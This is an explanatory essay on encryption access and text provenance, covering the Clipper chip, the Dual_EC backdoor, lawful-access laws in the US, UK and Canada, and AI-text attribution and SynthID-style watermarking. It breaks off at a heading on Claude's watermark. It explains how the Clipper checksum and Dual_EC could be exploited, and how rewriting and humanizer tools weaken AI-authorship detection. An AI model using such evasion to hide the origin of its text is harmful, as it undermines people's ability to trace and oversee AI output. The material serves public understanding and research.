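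General-purpose models can now do this without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models who had written each one. The best three named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They described the companies' styles in similar terms, associating Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. For texts from the other eight companies, the best model was right only 35% of the time. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

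Attribution is less accurate on text that differs from the training data. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate each of five model families, then attributed each text to the family whose imitation gave its wording the highest probability. This was 99.7% accurate on the kinds of text and model versions used in training, but 74% accurate when both the subject matter and the model version were new. That was still nine percentage points better than the next-best method. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods performed up to 70% worse on book-length texts from models not included in training.

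Models can share a style, much as phones can share a noise pattern. Companies sometimes train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, and the new model may pick up the old one's style. In a test by Desai and colleagues, the best three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's public complaint that Moonshot had distilled Claude, but doesn't prove it. Ko and colleagues correctly identified the source of all six distilled models whose origin they knew, so style may be more useful for studying how models are related than for proving who wrote a particular text.

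People can also disguise a writing style, which is far easier than replacing a sensor. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) showed that targeted rewriting can weaken attribution, so a method that scores well on unaltered text may fail when someone has a reason to cheat. Detectors that only judge whether a text came from AI have the same weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written texts after "humanizer" tools had reworked them. Yet one leading detector, Pangram, flagged 80% of recent abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and none of the 9,687 fully human documents in Desai and colleagues' test. These two results are compatible because lightly edited text does contain some AI writing, but a student who used a permitted editing tool could still face an accusation.

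Style attribution is therefore good enough for an informed guess about unedited text from the three biggest companies. It is too unreliable to prove the source when the text may come from a smaller company, a new model or someone trying to hide its origin.

The parallel with cameras is also limited because a sensor fingerprint points to one device, and often to its owner. A model's style is the same for everyone who uses it, so it works like a presence mark. People's own prose can reveal much more about who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the text nor the authorship of the reviews had ever been public, but the model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Having an AI rewrite the text gave only partial protection, because the content still contained clues.

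## Key escrow and the Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip in a press release on 16 April 1993, whereas printer makers kept quiet about their dots and nobody planned the sensor fingerprint. The chip would scramble telephone calls but let police with legal authority unscramble them. The White House directive behind it, *Public Encryption Management* (1993), promised that this access would "not be concealed from the American public".

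The government wanted to keep wiretaps useful. Police had rarely come across encrypted calls because the equipment was expensive and awkward to use, but it was getting cheaper. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with DES, a published government standard. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and that officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it in return for a large government order. The work may have been less hurried, since John Podesta, a White House aide, wrote in July 1993 that the contract to design the chip dated from late 1991.

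The alternative was key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that the state can obtain it.

### A call and a wiretap

Suppose a lawyer calls a client and both have AT&T's device. When they press a button, the two devices exchange numbers and each computes the same 80-bit session key, which is used only for that call. An eavesdropper who hears the exchange can't work out the key. The chips then encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed.

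Before the conversation starts, each chip sends the other a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, list its three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's own key | 80 bits | Lets police recover the key to the call |
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells police which chip's key to ask for |
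| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check the field |

The factory gave every chip its own permanent 80-bit key. The chip also encrypted the whole law enforcement access field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had accepted a valid access field, so that people could not use the strong cipher while blocking government access.

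The factory's computer split each chip's key into two components using "exclusive or", an operation on two strings of bits that gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the key is 1100 and the randomly chosen first component is 1010, the second must be 0110. A thief who steals only one component learns nothing about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely. One component went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury.

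Police first needed legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order. A special computer used the family key to open the access field and displayed the chip's serial number. The police sent this number to both escrow agents and certified that the wiretap was lawful, and a government lawyer had to confirm it. Officers from each agency then carried their component to the police by hand, on floppy disks. The computer combined the two components into the chip's key, used it to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call. The police needed only one chip's key to hear both speakers, since both used the same session key. When the authorisation ran out, the police had to erase the chip's key and confirm this to the escrow agents.

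The access field also identified the device, much like the serial number in a printer's dots. Before either escrow agent had approved anything, police with the special computer could read the serial number of any Clipper device on a line they were tapping. Podesta pointed out that the family key could not reveal what anyone said, and that the escrow agents would hold no names.

### What Blaze found

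Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA lent him a prototype computer card that used the same escrow system and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. He discovered that the receiving chip relied on the 16-bit checksum to verify access fields. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so someone who kept trying made-up fields would eventually find one that passed. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but the field would be useless to the police.

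Officials played this down. NIST (1994) insisted that the scheme had met its basic design objective. Denning, an outside reviewer, and Smid, the manager of the escrow programme, estimated that finding a false field would take about 42 minutes. AT&T's telephone device would time out long before that, and later cards could lock after too many failed attempts. This was a reasonable answer for telephone calls, but Denning and Smid conceded that the trick might work for email, where a delay matters much less.

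The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would let two people talk without the police being able to listen in, but would not let a third party break into a conversation. The chip therefore could not guarantee police access to the calls of people willing to cheat, and the criminals whom police most wanted to hear had the best reason to cheat.

### The case for Clipper and the objections

The government's case for Clipper was stronger than its critics usually allowed. Clipper gave police no new legal power to listen. Most people's calls had no encryption at all, so a Clipper owner would gain protection from everyone except officials with legal authority. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, giving about 17 million times as many possible keys. No agency could unlock a call alone, and anyone who distrusted the arrangement could buy something else. Podesta accepted that some criminals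 would do that, but expected most buyers to choose Clipper because it would be strong, simple and easy to find. That expectation was plausible, since many criminals use ordinary phones.

Many cryptographers objected to Skipjack, the chip's secret cipher. The government kept it secret because manufacturers could otherwise have built phones that used it without escrow. It invited five outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. However, according to their report, which PRIVACY Forum archived, one of them was also working on the use of the chip in AT&T's device. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and cryptographers have found no back door in it.

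The stored keys were a harder problem, because a database of keys to the nation's telephones would attract spies and criminals, and would become more valuable with every device sold. Splitting each key between two escrow agents helped protect against a single thief or corrupt official, but both agents belonged to the executive branch, which also did the wiretapping. Walker (1994) told Congress that most Americans would accept key escrow if a law established it and the courts held the keys. That would have reduced some of the distrust, but not the danger of theft.

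Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. An opinion article in The Hill later pointed out that it was also unclear whether the US would share keys with other governments.

Making Clipper voluntary was perhaps the scheme's deepest weakness. Careful criminals would avoid it if they were free to use other encryption, but banning the alternatives would mean banning private conversation that the government could not decrypt. In 1993 the White House declined to rule out legal restrictions on stronger encryption. In February 1994, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* stated that the administration would not propose any. The FBI seems to have seen the difficulty. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that documents the center obtained show the bureau believed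 Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory.

### Public rejection and the end of escrow

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, only two of them favourable. This is weaker evidence of public opinion than it sounds, because EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. A poll of 1,000 Americans, reported in Time (1994), is more informative. Two-thirds thought the privacy of calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed Clipper when informed about it. Many respondents were presumably hearing of Clipper for the first time, so the pollster's description may have influenced their answers.

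Buyers were no keener. A secret government briefing from February 1993, which EPIC (1993) published, described a plan to buy 9,000 AT&T devices for about $9 million. The government remained the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device*. No other company built a full product around the chip.

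Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks the paper may have hastened the end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway because the key database was too dangerous and special chips were too expensive when software could encrypt almost for free. His view is supported by the government's continued promotion of escrow for several years after the flaw became public. In 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys, and offered to let manufacturers export stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way to recover the keys.

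Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and campaign groups to find out why this also failed. They concluded that the decisive argument was American companies' claim that foreigners would not buy products the US government could open. The European Commission's rejection of key escrow in October 1997 made the claim more believable. But Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told them nobody had looked closely at whether it was true. Another former NSA official gave more credit to court rulings that treated computer code as protected speech. The government gave up its main means of pressure in September 1999, when it removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. NIST did not formally withdraw the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until 2015.

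### Weakening products in secret

Intelligence agencies have also gained access to encrypted messages without telling users. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA carried on until 2018.

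The ownership and the rigged machines are well documented. The reporters worked from the two agencies' internal histories, whose authenticity officials did not dispute, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. The operation's success is harder to judge, because most public claims about it come from those same histories.

The evidence about Dual_EC is less complete. Dual_EC is a random-number generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006 after the NSA promoted it. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. It outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ and uses the first coordinate of sP as the next value of s.

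Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ)

The output nearly reveals sQ, since it leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate. An attacker who knows d can try all 65,536 possibilities, multiply each candidate point by d and check which one correctly predicts the next output. From then on, the attacker knows everything the generator will produce. Without d, finding the next secret number is believed to be infeasible.

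Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, presented this problem in 2007. They showed that a back door was possible but did not accuse anyone of building one. In 2013 newspapers published parts of an NSA budget document, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described efforts to influence encryption standards and insert weaknesses into commercial products. The New York Times reported that other leaked memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered this weakness. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In September 2013 NIST advised against using the generator, which it later removed from the standard.

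The mathematics and the withdrawal are therefore certain, but we can only infer that the NSA held d. The inference is strong because the agency supplied the points and has never shown that it chose them innocently. In 2015 the NSA's director of research called its continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 regrettable, but did not admit to a back door.

Clipper's purpose was public but its design was classified, while Dual_EC's design was public but nobody admitted to a hidden purpose, if it had one. Experts found serious problems in both within about a year. Officials then had to defend Clipper in public, and customers could refuse it. Dual_EC stayed in the standard for six years after the warning, partly because nobody could prove that it had a hidden purpose. Crypto AG's customers had neither an admission nor an honest account of the design to study, and they kept buying for decades.

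Announcing a mandate is therefore useful, since it let experts find Clipper's flaw and let the public reject the scheme. But the announcement alone would not have been enough, because Blaze also needed a working card and permission to publish, both of which came from the NSA. A national announcement also didn't necessarily reach the people using the phones. *Response to NAS Crypto Questions* (Shostack, 1994) describes two AT&T devices shown at a hackers' conference. Their documentation never mentioned Clipper, though it disclaimed responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the line.

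### Whether access can be kept to one party

Even a government that announces its access and follows its own rules may make users less safe. In 1997 a group of cryptographers warned that building key escrow securely on a national scale was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field", as Jarvis and Martin recount. Several of them, including Blaze, returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015), after Apple began encrypting iPhones by default and the FBI objected.

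One argument against guaranteed access is that it weakens a protection many modern messaging apps provide. These apps constantly make new keys and delete the old ones, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access requires someone to keep a means of opening those messages. Clipper was especially weak in this way, because a chip's key never changed and would have opened every recorded call the device had ever made. Built-in access also makes systems more complicated, so mistakes are harder to find, and it gives attackers one place to steal the keys to many people's data. A company that can open messages for one government will also find it hard to refuse others.

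Systems other than Clipper also provide evidence for this. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC with a point Q of Juniper's own, and Checkoway and colleagues (2016) found that an intruder had replaced that point in 2012. Changing this one number in a suspect design was enough to make it possible to decrypt customers' traffic, so the intruder did not have to build a back door from nothing. Intruders have also broken into telephone companies' wiretap systems.

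The best reply is that risk comes in degrees and companies already guard secrets of this kind. Apple and Google hold keys that approve software updates, and a thief with one could do enormous harm, yet nobody concludes that updates should stop. In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed that police should be able to unlock a phone only after having it in their physical possession for a long time and getting the manufacturer's authorisation. Each phone would store its own unlocking secret, so there would be no central database to steal, and nobody could use the method to search millions of phones remotely.

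This is a good answer to the claim that all access is equally dangerous. It doesn't remove the danger, because companies use update keys rarely and under tight control, whereas police would want phones unlocked every day, and each request is another chance for fraud or error. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends partly on how often encryption keeps investigators from getting evidence. Blaze noted that in 2010 American wiretaps encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and that it never prevented police from getting the evidence. But that was before phones and popular messaging apps encrypted so much by default, so the figure is weak evidence of how often encryption blocks investigators today.

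Savage's proposal also requires the police to have physical possession of the phone. A wiretap has to work remotely, during the conversation and without the speakers noticing, so the physical safeguard that makes his design attractive cannot be used for the kind of access Clipper was meant to provide.

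## Laws that require access and secrecy

Clipper phones were optional, and few people bought them. In October 1994, while officials were still promoting the chip, the US Congress made another kind of access compulsory through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can tap a line. Many other democracies have similar "lawful access" laws, and some of them forbid a company to reveal what the government has told it to build.

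### From capability to warrant

A warrant gives investigators a right to information but doesn't ensure that they can get it. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), written to help a minister defend a new bill, describe a case in which Canada's intelligence service had a warrant to track a suspect's phone. The phone company had no equipment to do this, so officers had to follow the suspect in person. In another case, a missing 16-year-old made an emergency call. The phone company could identify the tower that had carried the call, but not the phone's last location.

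Lawful access usually has two stages. The government first requires a company to build and maintain a technical capability. Later, the police or an intelligence agency gets a warrant for a particular person, and the company uses the capability to comply.

Suppose a company stores backups of people's phones, and only the customers hold the keys. If the police arrive with a warrant, the company can give them only scrambled data. The government then orders the company to make sure it can read the backups. To obey, the company has to redesign the product for all its customers, although nobody has yet asked for anyone's data. A year later, the police bring a warrant for one customer, and the company decrypts and hands over only that customer's backup.

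A government can keep its orders secret even when the law that lets a minister order companies to build access is public. The statute does not name the companies that have received an order, so readers can't tell whether their own provider is one of them.

### CALEA and the UK's notices

The US, the UK and Canada handle this first stage quite differently. Canada's rules are in Bill C-22, which is not yet law.

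| | US: CALEA | UK: Investigatory Powers Act | Canada: Bill C-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to build access | Telephone companies and, since a 2005 ruling, broadband and many internet-calling companies | Any telecommunications or postal operator that receives a notice | Classes of "core providers", and any electronic service provider that receives an order |
| Who decides | Congress, with a regulator filling in details | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | The cabinet by regulation, or a minister with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval |
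| Can users find out? | Yes, from the law and published rules | Only if the minister permits it | Yes for regulations; for orders, only if the minister permits it |
| Encryption | A company must decrypt only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key | A notice can require a company to remove encryption that it applied | As in CALEA, with an added exemption for "systemic" weaknesses |

CALEA is the most open of these laws. The statute lists what a network must be able to do, and industry bodies write the technical standards. Officials cannot dictate a particular design, and a phone company employee has to activate each tap inside the company's premises. Americans can easily learn that the police are able to tap their phone lines, but not whether they are doing so.

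This openness does not seem to have made wiretaps useless. American courts were still authorising thousands of them in 2010, 16 years after Congress passed CALEA. That is some evidence that an access capability can work without being secret. It is not conclusive, because suspects could hardly avoid the telephone network in 2010 but can now change messaging apps in a minute.

In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to provide access. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The company and its staff may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. Since Parliament amended the Act in 2024, ministers can also require companies to warn them before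 making changes that would reduce access.

Officials will neither confirm nor deny that any notice exists. The usual argument is that this policy has to apply to every case. If officials issued a denial whenever there was no notice, their silence in other cases would confirm that there was one, and criminals could work out which services to avoid.

### The Apple case

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts most of what people store in iCloud with keys held only on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant.

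On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice in January. The notice reportedly demanded a general ability to read fully encrypted material, including that of users outside the UK. Apple declined to comment. Two weeks later, it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK and announced that existing users there would have to switch it off. Apple said it was disappointed but did not explain why it could no longer offer the feature in the UK. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. The withdrawal could count as compliance only for British users, because the feature stayed available elsewhere.

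Apple also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about official surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to conceal the parties' names and even the existence of the case. On 5 March it asked for the hearing not to appear on the public list. Singh and Johnson (2025) wrote in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that holding a hearing entirely in secret would have been "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April they refused to keep even the "bare details" of the case private, although the law required them to accept the government's view of the risk to national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed.

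The campaign group Privacy International, which brought its own complaint with the civil-liberties group Liberty and two individuals, argued that press coverage had already made the government's claim to secrecy irrelevant. The secrecy had also caused trouble with an ally. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she first learned of the matter from press reports. Five members of Congress asked for permission to discuss the reported notice, but the tribunal had no power to give it.

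The tribunal then told the government and Apple to agree on "assumed facts" so that as much of the argument as possible could be held in public, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Lawyers could then debate whether such a notice would be lawful without anyone confirming that one existed. But in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the notice and issued another, limited to British users. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* attributes the withdrawal to American pressure. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, while Privacy International and Liberty continued theirs.

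Apple filed a new claim in July 2026, and the tribunal heard arguments about secrecy on 17 September. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) explain in their judgment that one part of the hearing was public, another excluded the campaign groups, and the last excluded Apple too. Apple therefore could not hear everything the government told the judges about a notice to Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented the case for whoever was excluded.

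On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would harm national security, and they confirmed that Apple had received it. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The ruling came more than 21 months after the first press report. The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

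Apple could not name the order, but it signalled it by removing a feature in one country and keeping it everywhere else. The order had already leaked, so we can't tell how many customers would otherwise have understood the signal. It was possible only because Apple chose to withdraw something that customers could see. They would have noticed nothing if Apple had left the feature in place and secretly kept a spare key.

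### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's House of Commons passed Bill C-22 on 18 June 2026, after a detailed committee review limited to 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). The Senate passed it 58 to 6 on 3 December with amendments, so it has gone back to the Commons.

Part 2 of the bill covers anyone who provides an "electronic service" to people in Canada or does business there. The June text of the House of Commons of Canada's *An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) defines this as any service, or feature of one, that involves "the creation, recording, storage, processing, transmission, reception, emission or making available of information" in intangible form. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt point out in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (2026) that this definition, read literally, would include a sundial, since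 it tells the time by optical means.

An AI chat service clearly fits the definition, because it creates, processes and transmits digital information. The company would have to build a capability only if the cabinet added AI companies to the list of core providers or the minister ordered it to build one. Even without either step, the minister could ask it to help test equipment used for access. Public Safety Canada gives a telecommunications company as its example of a core provider. It mentions OpenAI as a foreign company that police could ask for existing records under Part 1 of the bill.

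If the minister gave an AI company an order, the order could require the company to have a tool for finding a user's stored conversations and handing them over under a warrant. It could also require the company to keep some metadata, such as when and from where people connected, for up to six months. The bill does not allow this retention rule to cover the content of conversations.

The company could not tell its users about the order, because clause 15 forbids it to reveal the order's contents, its existence, or even that the minister invited the company to comment on it. The minister can permit disclosure. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, must approve each order, which expires within two years. A review agency gets a copy of each order, and the minister must publish a report every year.

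OpenMedia, a Canadian campaign group, objects that people would have no right to know about orders affecting services they rely on. The annual report would only partly address this objection, because it might show how many orders the minister had issued but not whose products had changed.

A company would also have to give the minister 15 days' notice before challenging an order. Public Safety Canada says this allows time to make sure sensitive information stays confidential during the case. The Canadian Bar Association's *The new lawful access bill is better, but C-22 still needs work* recommends dropping the notice requirement. It also proposes that the minister justify secrecy separately for each order, that the secrecy expire, and that the government have to prove to a judge that it is necessary. Under its proposals, foreign companies could tell their own governments about an order, which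 Apple apparently could not do. These changes are modest, since they would still allow secrecy wherever the minister could give a good reason for it.

Senators changed some of this but kept the basic design. In committee, they added a rule that every obligation must be necessary and proportionate, over the objections of the bill's sponsor and the police. They also tightened the definition of a "systemic vulnerability", a weakness that a company may refuse to create. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) says the definition still leaves out risks that relate only to people under a warrant. The government opposes the necessity rule, so the Commons may remove it.

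On the last day of debate, the Senate voted 49 to 13 against a ban on using Part 2 to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that Senator Tony Dean first called the ban an attempt to erode police powers, then called it unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When another senator asked whether it could be both, Dean replied that he obviously believed it could.

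Supporters often say the bill would help Canada catch up with other countries. Public Safety Canada calls Canada the only Western democracy without such a framework, and Lyn and colleagues, who oppose the bill as drafted, agree that Canada needs one. But the comparison with the US is weaker than it sounds because, as the law professor Geist points out, the bill borrows CALEA's wording on decryption and applies it to messaging services, which Congress left out. The messaging app Signal has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. If it left, Canadians would at least know that something had happened, as the British did after Apple's withdrawal.

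### Gags on demands for one person's data

Gag rules also apply to demands for a particular customer's records. In the US, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand records such as a subscriber's name, address and billing history from a phone or internet company. The FBI does not need a judge's approval to send the letter, but cannot use it to demand the content of messages. It can forbid the company to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or put someone in danger.

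Secrecy is easier to accept with these letters than with a capability order, because a suspect who hears about the letter may flee or destroy evidence. That danger passes, but the gags often used to last indefinitely. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and sued. He could not identify himself as its recipient until 2010 or publish the whole letter until 2015. The FBI had interpreted its power to demand "records" as covering a customer's web browsing history and online purchases, and Merrill could not tell Congress this while it debated whether to renew the law.

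Since Congress changed the rules in 2015, the government has had to ask a court to uphold a gag if the company objects to it. The FBI must also reconsider each gag when the investigation closes or, if it is still open, three years after it began. A federal appeals court upheld the revised system in 2017. Companies may publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad ranges such as 0 to 499, so readers can't tell whether a company reporting that range has received no letters or hundreds.

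Under a milder provision in Part 1 of the Canadian bill, police could demand, without a judge's prior approval, that a phone or internet company confirm whether it serves a certain person or number. They could forbid the company to mention the demand for up to a year if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosure would jeopardise the investigation. The Canadian Bar Association wants the secrecy limited to 90 days unless a court approves an extension.

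A gag of this kind can end with the investigation. A capability order isn't tied to an investigation, so the government has no comparable point at which to lift the secrecy. The two-year limit in Bill C-22 and the regular review of American gags are both attempts to force someone to reconsider the secrecy.

Companies under a gag have found other ways to warn their customers. In 2013 the American email service Lavabit closed after the government demanded its encryption keys, and its owner told customers that he could not legally explain why. Other companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing if one arrives. Apple included such a statement about one type of order in its first transparency report, in 2013, and left it out of later reports. Readers could not tell whether Apple had received an order or had only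 changed its reporting. A canary also works only if the government can't force a company to keep publishing a false one, and American courts have not settled whether it can.

### When outsiders get in

The Greek wiretapping case shows what can happen when a company does not properly supervise access built into its network. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone Greece used telephone switches made by Ericsson, which had added wiretapping functions in a software update. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing the taps and keeping records of them. In 2004 intruders installed software that turned on the wiretapping functions and hid the evidence. The switches then sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones.

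The intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister and several other ministers. The intrusion was discovered only because a change to the intruders' software in January 2005 accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the program in March. Vodafone removed it almost immediately, which made the culprits harder to trace. The public did not learn about the intrusion until February 2006. The companies disagreed about whether Vodafone had known that its switches contained the wiretapping functions.

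The built-in functions saved them from having to build a wiretapping system themselves, but the intruders still needed expert knowledge of the switches and perhaps help from an insider. Vodafone had no record that would have revealed the unauthorised taps.

The intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers whom the US government links to China, were much larger. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other companies, and had targeted the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American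 telecommunications companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries.

The Canadian Bar Association's claim that the Salt Typhoon hackers exploited back doors required by CALEA goes further than the public evidence. According to official advisories, the hackers mostly exploited known flaws that companies had failed to fix in routers and other network equipment. The hackers reached wiretap systems, but nobody has shown publicly that they used those systems to get in. They would probably still have stolen the call records without CALEA.

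But they would have had less to find about surveillance. Details of the government's wiretap requests could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has discovered. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ruled that CALEA already required those companies to secure their networks against such intrusions. It withdrew the ruling that November, after its leadership changed.

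In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to assume that hackers could intercept ordinary calls and texts, and therefore to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. Two months later, British iPhone users began to lose the option of end-to-end encryption for their backups.

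## Watermarks in AI-generated text and files

The EU's AI Act also makes companies change their products, but it lets them tell users about the change. On 14 August 2026, 12 days after the Act's marking duty took effect, Anthropic published an explanation of the watermark in Claude's text. The method adapts SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind already used in its Gemini chatbot and had explained in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024).

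### How the key picks a word

To choose each token, SynthID-Text runs a small knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the secret key with the previous four tokens to compute a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can compute again.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws the candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times.
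4. It pairs off the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number. If they tie, it picks either at random.
5. It repeats this with the next round's numbers until one candidate remains.

A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, but a single round is enough to show why the method works. Suppose again that the text so far is "The sea was" and the model gives "calm" a probability of 60% and "still" 40%. The software draws two candidates, and the key can number the two words in four equally likely ways:

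| Numbers from the key | Chance of writing "calm" | Chance that the chosen word has a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "calm" 1, "still" 0 | 84% | 84% |
| "calm" 0, "still" 1 | 36% | 64% |
| Both 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Both 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 62% |

In the first row, "calm" loses only if both candidates are "still", which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. On average, though, "calm" appears 60% of the time, which is the probability the model assigned it. But 62% of chosen words have a 1, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and this small surplus is the watermark.

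If the model had given "calm" a probability of 99%, the chosen word would have a 1 only 50.5% of the time, which leaves almost no watermark.

Dathathri and colleagues call a tournament with two candidates per match "non-distortionary", because it preserves the model's probabilities on average. Larger matches leave a stronger mark but lower the quality of the text. Their software also skips the watermark when the same four tokens recur within a response, since reusing a seed can cause repetitive loops.

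### How a detector finds the pattern

A detector with the key recomputes the numbers for every token in a passage and takes their average. It does not need the model.

A simpler scheme makes the statistics easier to follow. Suppose the key counts half of all possible words as "marked" at each position. A 200-word passage written without the key should contain about 100 marked words, and the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector finds 130 marked words, then

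z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would score this high only about once in 90,000 passages. SynthID-Text itself is more complicated, because each token has a number for every round rather than a single mark, and later rounds add less evidence than early ones.

Short passages give much weaker evidence. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a paragraph with eight swappable words, seven of which match the key. That is a higher proportion than 130 out of 200, but about one in 28 unmarked paragraphs with eight swappable words would have at least seven matches by chance.

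Tests on real text give weaker results than the 200-word example. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran Google's public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. At that setting, it caught 39% of marked 200-token prose passages (roughly 150 words) and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages.

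The detector did little better than guessing on computer code. Given one watermarked and one unmarked program, it scored the watermarked one higher about 55% to 57% of the time. Code leaves the model few free choices, and the programs were short. More than a quarter of them were identical with and without the watermark. A company's own detector may do better, since Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest scoring method.

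### Claude's watermark

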